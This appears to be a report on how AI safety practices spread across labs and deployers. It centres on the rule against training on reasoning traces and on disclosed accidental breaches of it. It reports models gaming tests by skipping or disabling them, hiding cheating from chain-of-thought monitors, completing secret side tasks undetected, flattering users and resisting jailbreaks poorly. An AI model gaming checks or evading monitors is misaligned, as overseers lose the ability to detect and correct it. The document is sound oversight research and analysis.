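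*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2013) drew on observations and interviews with staff in English intensive care units. The programme's effect varied widely between units, and many staff saw it as another government instruction about a problem they thought they had mostly dealt with. An earlier paper from the same research, *What Counts?* (2012), found that units also differed in how they took blood samples and decided what to record as a catheter infection. Two units that reported the same infection rate could therefore have had different actual rates.

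The English result also suggests that a similar trend may have contributed to Michigan's improvement, since Michigan had no comparison group. A randomised trial of the American programme makes it less likely that such a trend explains all of the improvement. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) assigned 45 intensive care units to start at once or wait. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started at once, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those that waited. The first group had more room to improve, but the difference between the groups remained after adjustment.

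The hospital evidence indicates that a written checklist does not guarantee the results of the programme it came from. Training and local leadership probably account for part of the difference, but it is unclear how much, because none of these studies randomly assigned some hospitals to receive the text alone and others to receive the text with training.

### Why labs try not to grade a model's reasoning

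Many AI models write a reasoning trace while working towards an answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour. To keep the trace useful for monitoring, labs have adopted a rule that training should not reward or penalise its contents.

This happens because of how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to repair some software until its tests pass, and the model writes in its reasoning trace that it will disable the tests because the repair looks hard. A grader that checks only the tests gives full marks, but a monitor that reads the trace detects the cheating. If the lab then lowers the model's score for such thoughts, the model can improve its score either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, in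 which case the monitor can't detect the cheating.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that this happens. It first measured how useful the reasoning traces were. During training, what was then OpenAI's most advanced model found two ways to cheat on almost any coding task: quitting the program before all the tests had run, and making the tests skip themselves. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cases when it monitored both the model's reasoning and its actions, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

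Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model with the monitor's verdict as part of its score. At first, the model solved more tasks without cheating more. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating. Because it is hard to tell when a model has reached that stage, the researchers suggest that labs may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat weaker or more expensive model in return for a reasoning trace they can trust.

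OpenAI had already said, when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, that it could not train the trace to comply with its policies if it wanted to monitor the trace later, and the March paper supplied the evidence. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It called the ability to monitor traces a fragile opportunity and urged developers to measure it, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. It did not propose an absolute ban on grading traces.

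In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). It is hard to say whether Anthropic copied this practice from OpenAI, because "continued" implies an older practice and both companies had helped write the joint paper. By the end of 2025, the rule and the evidence for it were public, and a competent lab could understand both in an afternoon.

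### Three labs and their breaches

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning traces of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later reported it in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. The update's passage on the error does not explain how staff found it, and Anthropic has blacked out some of the related text.

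Reward code that can see a reasoning trace does not always grade it. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total, for example, gives the same score whatever the trace contains. But Anthropic says the code sometimes included preference models, which are AI models that judge how good a response is. A preference model could easily mark down a trace that contains a plan to cheat. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

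In one test, Mythos Preview did as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not hiding calculations in odd wording. In another, the model had to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its trace. Neither test can show what the error did, because neither compares the model with a version trained without it.

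Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier breaches at Anthropic. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it might be working against its developers. In one breach, an unrelated error exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training, when exposure could have had more influence on the finished model. Before that, Claude Opus 4 had trained with its traces exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

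In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own traces out of training. OpenAI then built an automatic system to detect such errors, ran it on past training and found that it had made the same mistake. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Before publication, OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and changed it in response to criticism. Although Redwood had been following the subject closely, it had not noticed from outside that OpenAI was breaking the rule.

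Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI's evidence. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its scores were about the same whether or not it could see the reasoning. OpenAI's own measure of how easy a model's reasoning traces are to monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained the smaller GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

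Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is about effects too small for OpenAI's methods to detect. For example, the model might mention a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader might mark it down only then. That would be 15 in every million episodes overall, too few to change the grader's average score, but training includes so many episodes that the model might still learn never to mention the subject. Redwood puts the chance that the error hid such an effect at about 3%. OpenAI could help outsiders narrow that down by publishing how much reinforcement learning it did, but it treats the figure as a commercial secret.

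On 13 October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to its newest model. The same day, Google disclosed that in one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage cheating had accidentally been applied to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Google went back to it to estimate the effect of grading the reasoning trace, and reported the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

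*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, cheating was mentioned about as often as before.

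Suppose there were 100 cases of cheating at the start and the total then rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions. About 89 of the first 100 cases would have appeared in the traces, compared with about 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the cases in the traces would have concluded that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

| Lab | What the error reached | Measured effect | The lab's conclusion |
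|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 8% of episodes for several released models | No direct comparison | Effect unknown, but some effect plausible |
| OpenAI | 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking | None detected | Substantial damage unlikely |
| Google | One small run, not used in a released model | Unmentioned cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Grading the trace made the model mention cheating less |

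These conclusions are compatible. Google's penalty targeted cheating, which the model then stopped mentioning, whereas the reasoning seems to have had little effect on the scores OpenAI's grader gave. The Google result therefore shows that the effect Baker and colleagues produced on purpose can also happen by accident, but not that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic suffered similar damage.

### Was know-how what the labs lacked?

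The breaches have simpler explanations than a rule that spread without the skill to follow it, and those explanations vary from case to case.

Claude Opus 4 is the only released model in this group whose breach might predate the rule. Anthropic released it in May 2025, after OpenAI's paper but before the joint one, and by Redwood's account the company's priorities were unclear at the time. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic had not yet adopted the rule than that it followed the rule badly. The same excuse does not apply to the 2026 models, although the faulty code might be older than the models it affected.

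Anthropic's failure to keep its models' reasoning traces out of training probably resulted partly from giving the task low priority. Redwood Research does not regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's case for its models' safety did not rely much on the traces. Anthropic itself says that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to find out whether it is attempting something harmful, so the company has less reason to spend time protecting the traces. Still, it intended to keep them out of training, and it describes the errors in its development process as showing "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

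Preventing the problem would have been cheap. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks, that any of them could have exposed the traces, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours, by inspecting what the graders received in 100 random episodes, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Redwood calls this account wild speculation, but the part about sampling is easy to check:

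| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | More than 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the inspector knows what to look for and that the 1.5% applies to all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning. On those assumptions, inspection by hand would have caught the big error and almost certainly missed the tiny one. For such small errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

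OpenAI's breach is the hardest to blame on a lack of understanding. Its researchers had published the main evidence for the rule, and Redwood Research had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into following it. But until the company built the scanner, it had no dependable way to notice a mistake. The simplest explanation for OpenAI's breach, and for Anthropic's later errors, is an ordinary software error that went unchecked. Low priority would help explain why Anthropic's errors went unchecked for so long. The public account of Google's run is too brief to show which cause is more likely.

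Know-how matters at a more practical level, because the routes from a trace to a grader differ between labs' training systems. But knowledge of those routes can be written down, since OpenAI put a good deal of it into a scanner. Ontario's hospitals may have had a similar problem, since nothing in their reports of near-perfect use showed that anything was wrong.

There is a stronger case for missing know-how in the parts of the problem that the rule does not mention. A lab can keep every grader away from the trace and still shape what the model writes there, in at least four ways:

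- **Filtering examples.** Before reinforcement learning, labs train models to imitate selected examples. Anthropic used some examples taken from earlier models' transcripts, after filters that could read the reasoning had removed some of them.
- **Inheritance.** Those earlier models had learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model may pick up the habit.
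- **Spillover.** Training a model to give acceptable answers can also change how it reasons, especially if it does not clearly separate the two.
- **Repairs.** A lab that reads the traces, finds a way to cheat and fixes the faulty task leaves behind the kinds of cheating that the traces did not reveal. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that spillover matters more than the accidents do. He guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, though mostly through indirect pressure of this sort. Redwood Research therefore warns activists and lab staff against focusing too much on the rule, because a lab could follow it perfectly and still produce traces that reveal little.

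A lab would also need to recognise when that had happened, and the tools for this are recent. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its reasoning better than any other current model on the CoTControl benchmark. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody could have known this at the time.

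## How do safety practices reach the companies that deploy AI?

A company that uses AI models but doesn't train them depends on its supplier to expose their reasoning traces. It also has its own safety work, such as deciding which files a model may open and checking what the model does with them.

Deployers are far more numerous and varied than labs. In June 2026, about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics. The share was 58% in information and communication and 13% in construction. Most got their AI as free or purchased software, and only 11% said more than half of their staff had received any AI training. Some businesses may not know how much AI they use, since 55% of working people said they used it for work or education.

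Many smaller companies also leave technical safety to a supplier. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey of 2,112 UK businesses, found that 64% of small businesses had an outside cyber security provider. One chief executive said the IT provider "has the final say", and the owner of a very small business had turned to the grandchildren for advice. These answers concern cyber security in general, but the same people probably advise on AI.

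### Safeguards that come with the model

Deployers get some safeguards without having to learn about them. If a lab trains its model to refuse requests for malware, every company that uses the model benefits, including those that have never heard of the problem. The lab has in effect adopted the safeguard for all its customers at once, so the practice can spread without companies learning it from one another.

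A few model suppliers can spread safety practices to a large part of the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human involvement. Nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Better safeguards in those three model families would improve most of the agents, but faults would spread just as widely.

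Other safeguards come with the product but depend on its settings. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business create agents by filling in templates, and a person must approve each agent's actions unless the user changes that setting. But agents that start automatically, such as when a database changes, can run without approval. Platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer guardrails as optional extras, which, unlike defaults, protect only customers who know about them and switch them on.

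### A heating company opens its customer records

Suppose a heating-repair company uses an AI model to answer customer emails. The model can read customer records, book visits and issue refunds. The company files its records by address, so the record for a rented home covers both the tenant and the landlord. A tenant asks when the engineer is coming, and the model replies with the date and mentions that the landlord is behind on a payment.

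No general safeguard is likely to stop this, because the tenant's question is harmless and the company gave the model permission to read the record. The supplier can't know that one file covers two people who should not see each other's affairs.

| Step | What a supplier can ship | What the company must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmful requests | A trained model and filters | Whether the filters also block genuine customers |
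| Choosing permissions | Read-only access, refund limits, an approval step | Which details the model needs, and which refunds a person should approve |
| Testing | Testing software and general examples | Which of its own cases are likely to go wrong |
| Noticing failures | Logs and alerts | What a wrong answer looks like, and who will read the logs |
| Responding | A stop button and a way to restore data | Who may press it, whom to tell, and how to answer emails in the meantime |

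Local knowledge makes testing much more efficient. Suppose that one email in 25 concerns a rented home, and that the model reveals something about the landlord in 5% of its replies to those emails, or one reply in 500 overall. A manager who reads 100 replies chosen at random has an 18% chance of finding a leak. If she reads 100 replies to emails about rented homes instead, the chance is more than 99%. A supplier could provide the software for either test, but someone has to know that the leaks occur in replies about rented homes.

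Once she has found the leak, the best fix is probably to move landlords' details to a file that the model can't open. That prevents this kind of error completely, whereas an instruction to be discreet would work only if the model followed it every time.

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) gives a reason why suppliers cannot do all of this work. Using AI well requires knowing a company's workflows, how its data was produced and what its users want, and companies rarely write this down. The study, which follows AI workers moving between 16,000 American companies, measures productivity, so applying its findings to safeguards is an inference.

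Stopping the model may also be difficult. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that can act on their own, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so the heating company might have to shut down its booking system to stop its email assistant.

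### What suppliers tell their customers

A deployer that wants to check an AI agent's safety before buying it may find little public information. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as test results, guardrails and known incidents, on each of 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
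|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The suppliers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools, memory and permissions.

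The index covers public information up to 31 December 2025, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. An agent may therefore have a good safeguard even where its entry is blank, and a large customer may have access to documents that the public can't see. Suppliers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Contracts and guides can also give the customer a job that the supplier has not done. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI, and business platforms generally leave this to the customer. But customers often neglect it too. Saadeldin (2026) reports in *AI adoption insights* that small and medium-sized Australian businesses are much less likely to be open with customers about AI than to check its output.

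Few deployers press their suppliers about these issues. In the UK survey, 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, and 38% said that because they used established companies, security was not a major concern when they bought software. One medium-sized business bought a new customer database even though a manager had warned that it did not support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords.

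### Standards and laws

Deployers can use standards to organise the work that suppliers leave to them. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Following the framework, the heating company would put someone in charge, work out whom the assistant could affect, test it and deal with any problems found. The framework has no specific instruction to look at rented homes, but working through "map" might lead someone to ask whose details are in the records.

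ISO/IEC 42001 is more formal. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard's requirements, and ISO (2025) has set rules for those auditors. Organisations that use AI can be certified, as well as those that develop it.

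Such a certificate covers how an organisation manages AI but does not guarantee that a particular system is safe. It also has a limited scope. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, received one in November 2024 for four named services, including Bedrock, which customers use to build their own AI applications. AWS offers the certificate to those customers as assurance, but the auditors did not examine what the customers build.

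It is hard to tell how many deployers have their own certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. It lists 96,709 certificates for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and nearly 1.5 million for the quality standard ISO 9001. A count of certificates could also miss many businesses that follow good practices without being certified. In the UK survey, 24% of businesses had controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme, but only 5% said they held the certificate.

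Companies can easily ignore guidance that doesn't lead to a certificate. Among UK businesses that remembered seeing government advice on cyber security, 38% changed something as a result and 46% did nothing.

A law can reach deployers that would never look for a standard. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties. The heating company's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but European data protection law would still apply to its records. That law lets a company use only the personal data it needs. It also requires the company to report a serious leak within 72 hours of discovering it, so reporting depends on somebody reading the logs and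 noticing the leak.

### Pressure from customers and insurers

Cyber security offers a precedent for how customers could spread AI safeguards. Between the last two UK surveys, the share of large businesses that required their suppliers to hold a security certificate or accreditation rose from 21% to 41%. Over the same period, the share of small businesses certified under the Cyber Essentials scheme rose from 5% to 12%. The survey does not show that one change caused the other, and only 155 large businesses took part in the latest round. But one small technology business was considering Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it.

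Insurers could ask companies to plan for AI incidents, but there is better evidence that companies lack such plans than that insurers ask for them. *UK businesses bullish on AI* (Recamara) describes a 2026 survey of 200 British business leaders by the insurance broker Gallagher. Half of the businesses had introduced AI, but few had a plan for incidents involving it. Gallagher has a commercial interest in that finding, and the finding doesn't show whether insurers ask for such plans.

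*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 companies over 300 days, using a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to make each company's decisions. The model received the company's finances, appetite for risk, past losses and up to three possible AI suppliers. Its input also included how many of the company's "neighbours", most of them in the same industry, used AI or had insurance, and how much panic recent losses had caused among them.

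By the end of the runs, 84% of companies used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. An average of 1.3 companies went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without it. These figures come from only three pairs of runs and depend on invented prices and losses.

The simulation provides little evidence about safeguards, because no company in it could adopt one. Choosing a less risky supplier lowered a company's premium, but the pricing formula had no term for precautions such as testing or tighter permissions. Yuan and colleagues also left out the possibility that insured companies become more careless. Their result suggests that insurance could make companies more willing to use AI, but it doesn't show whether they would use it safely.

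The paper also reports a peer effect on AI use, but much of it came from rules built into the simulation. A company could start using AI only if the language model gave it a readiness score, from 0 to 1, that cleared a threshold. The prompt included the threshold, and a formula lowered it as more neighbours adopted AI. In the second half of the simulation, raising the share of neighbours with AI from zero to 60% lowered the threshold by roughly 0.12 to 0.15. The model's scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 as that share rose from zero to 100%.

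### Do deployers copy one another's safeguards?

Surveys show that many deployers have few safeguards of their own. Among UK businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI in late 2025, 24% had security practices for managing its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The share among current users may be higher than 24%, because the group includes companies that were only considering AI. But even if every company with these practices was already using AI, the share would be only about 35%.

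Saadeldin found that about half of the small and medium-sized Australian businesses using AI said they checked its output before it affected customers, which was the most commonly reported safeguard. Some of the options businesses could choose were easy to agree with. One, according to the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*, was a commitment to following best-practice guidelines.

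Neither survey measured whether companies added safeguards because their peers had them, and other explanations are at least as plausible. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool*, organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes adopt safeguards at nearly twice the rate of low-risk users. As with the labs' frameworks, companies may therefore take similar precautions because they face similar risks rather than because they imitate each other.

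Researchers could learn more by following the same deployers for several years and recording their suppliers, insurers and main customers as well as their safeguards. If most of one supplier's customers, across many industries, adopted a safeguard in the same month, the supplier would be the likely cause. If the safeguard spread gradually among companies in one industry that used different suppliers, imitation would be more plausible, although researchers would first have to rule out a new law or a demand from a shared customer.

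## What carries know-how that observation cannot?

Deployers can leave much of their technical safety to a supplier, but labs have to master it themselves. A lab that can't learn a practice by watching its rivals can hire someone who has done the work, run tests jointly with another lab, let in outsiders who have seen several labs, or join an industry body. A law can also force the lab that knows a method to publish it. Each channel overcomes only some of the obstacles to learning from other labs: secrecy, unspoken knowledge, local conditions and missing skill.

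| Channel | What it carries best | Who learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Practised skill and judgement | The new employer | The old employer may lose the skill |
| Joint testing | Faults in a rival's model, and experience of using a test on unfamiliar models | The labs that take part | Staff time and some exposure to a rival |
| Outside auditors | Comparisons between labs, and questions worth asking | Mainly the audited lab | Outsiders see the lab's secrets |
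| Industry bodies | Shared terms, standards and warnings | Members | Rivals have to agree |
| Forced disclosure | Methods that people can write down | Everyone | Less reward for inventing a method |

Nobody appears to have measured how much safety know-how passes through any of these channels, so the table's entries are judgements based on studies of general business performance and the experience of other industries.

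*Diffusion of tacit knowledge in a company* (Kycia, Niemczynowicz and Buszko, 2026) models unwritten knowledge as flowing like heat, from people who have more of it to people who have less. The flow also depends on how willing one person is to share with another. The model covers a single company and has not been tested on data, but it is useful for showing that willingness can vary from pair to pair, so an engineer might tell a government tester something she would never tell a rival.

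### Hiring people who have done the work

Labs often hire one another's staff. In May 2024, for example, Jan Leike, who had jointly led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic. Recruits can answer questions that no document covers and spot mistakes by watching their new colleagues work. But they may know only their own part of a practice that took a whole team, and they still owe their former employer confidentiality.

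Two large studies suggest that AI workers take useful knowledge with them when they change jobs, though both measured general performance rather than safety. Wang and colleagues estimated how much a company's productivity benefits from the AI investments of the firms it hires from. After allowing for the number of workers involved, the benefit was two to three times as large as that from investments in other information technology.

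The gain from hiring also depended on where the recruits came from. Companies gained substantially by hiring from firms that had few layers of management and ran many quick experiments, but little by hiring from others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to such firms producing generalists, who understand more of the work. If the same is true of safety, someone who has designed tests, read transcripts and argued about a release would be a more valuable recruit than someone who ran one step in a large team.

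In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it recruits from other high-scoring companies. After controlling for workforce size and assets, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a company value about 2.3% higher the next year. Companies whose position in the network suddenly improved were later worth about 10% more than similar companies, though the margin of error is wide.

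Recruits' knowledge could explain these results, but so could investors' enthusiasm for companies that attract sought-after staff. The link with earnings was weaker than the link with company value, and Li and colleagues say that financial outcomes do not directly measure knowledge transfer. Their sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded in those years.

Hiring may not bring know-how to the labs that need it most. In 2022, the 10% of companies that recruited the most AI workers hired 73% of those recruited, up from 56% in 2010. But the leading group changes. Each year, about 27% of the U.S. companies most central to the hiring network for AI workers dropped out of that group, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers. A small lab can therefore catch up, but it has to outbid richer rivals for people who know how to run a difficult test.

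### Two labs test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so the filters would not interfere with the tests.

OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at putting a company's standing instructions ahead of a user's conflicting requests, but worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models made few errors because they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors.

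Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as Claude. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

It is much harder to say what the exercise changed. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on flattery, false statements and resistance to misuse, but it released GPT-5 before the results came out, so Anthropic's tests probably contributed little to the improvement. The two companies' reports describe what each found in the other's models, but do not identify a working practice that either company adopted from the other.

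By running their tests on another lab's models, the testers could still learn which of their assumptions held only for their own models, which they could not have learned from a system card. A test that works well on a lab's own models may fail on another lab's because the model misunderstands the set-up or refuses for an unrelated reason. But the testers saw only how the other lab's models behaved. They did not watch its staff train a model or decide whether a worrying result should delay a release, which are the parts of safety work that documents convey worst.

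Rivalry also makes this kind of cooperation fragile. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while promising to keep access open for safety tests.

### What an auditor may pass on

Outside evaluators can learn from several labs. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out how it will use its three years of experience testing frontier models to help developers establish shared practices. It does not want to impose requirements, but says the practices could later inform formal technical standards. Its testers may be able to explain know-how that individual labs have never had reason to put into words.

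*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts check labs' safety claims and compare each lab's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. These auditors would have access to training processes, governance records and staff. Access to staff could matter because employees sometimes know about problems that their company has not disclosed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before one of the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

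The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

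Confidentiality limits how much of this can reach other labs. Under the proposal, a lab's directors and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else, including rival labs, would see a summary or a redacted version. At present, labs usually grant private access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Labs can also strongly influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

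An auditor could still pass on a question without revealing where she learned to ask it. Suppose she finds that one lab's reward code can read its model's reasoning traces. She can't describe that lab's code to her next client, but she can ask the client to show her exactly what its graders receive.

Such questions could be very valuable. Suppose twelve labs have the same hidden fault, and each has a 10% chance of finding it by itself this year (the figures are invented). On average, 1.2 labs will find it, but there is a 72% chance that at least one will. If an auditor prompted all the others to look whenever one lab found the fault, an average of 8.6 labs would find it. An auditor who worked with only three labs would raise each one's chance from 10% to 27%.

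The small number of labs makes it hard to keep a source anonymous. If the auditor has three clients, each can guess that a new question came from one of the other two. A lab that expects this may show her less. To address this, contracts could state which general lessons she may reuse and let the lab check them for secrets first.

Auditors also have to be independent, which can conflict with spreading know-how. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between labs and audit firms. This would make auditors less likely to favour a former or future employer, but it would also delay the moves that bring practical skill into auditing.

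### Industry bodies and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. One of its reports on how members manage severe risks shows why written agreement is not enough. Members broadly agree that a dangerously capable model needs safeguards before release. To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Microsoft asks whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. A newcomer could copy either phrase without knowing how much protection is sufficient. Someone who took part in earlier decisions could explain how the company reached them, and the Forum gives such people a place to meet. But the Forum is not a regulator, and its members share information voluntarily.

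OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since planned a body with a larger role. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It was still a plan in the latest reports, from late September.

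The model for the new authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf. But FINRA has powers that the new authority may lack. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, a government agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel members. The labs had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has yet said what the authority could do to a lab that ignored its standards. A lab could leave unless a law or large customers required membership.

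At the end of September, the White House announced its own agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, bring in independent auditors and have a committee of directors review progress. Duball reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

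On 3 December 2026, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

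The deadlines will soon create demand for auditors, but hiring one on time does not guarantee a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality, and that audits could become box-ticking. The published deadlines also don't require the six companies' auditors to compare what they learn. The planned standards authority would be a natural body to make those comparisons, if the labs gave it permission.

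### How nuclear plants came to inspect one another

The best-known precedent for competent outsiders spreading safety know-how through an industry comes from American nuclear power. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake after about twenty minutes, and because the reactor was running at low power, it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers.

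No such warning had reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania when a valve of the same kind stuck open there in March 1979. They too cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted.

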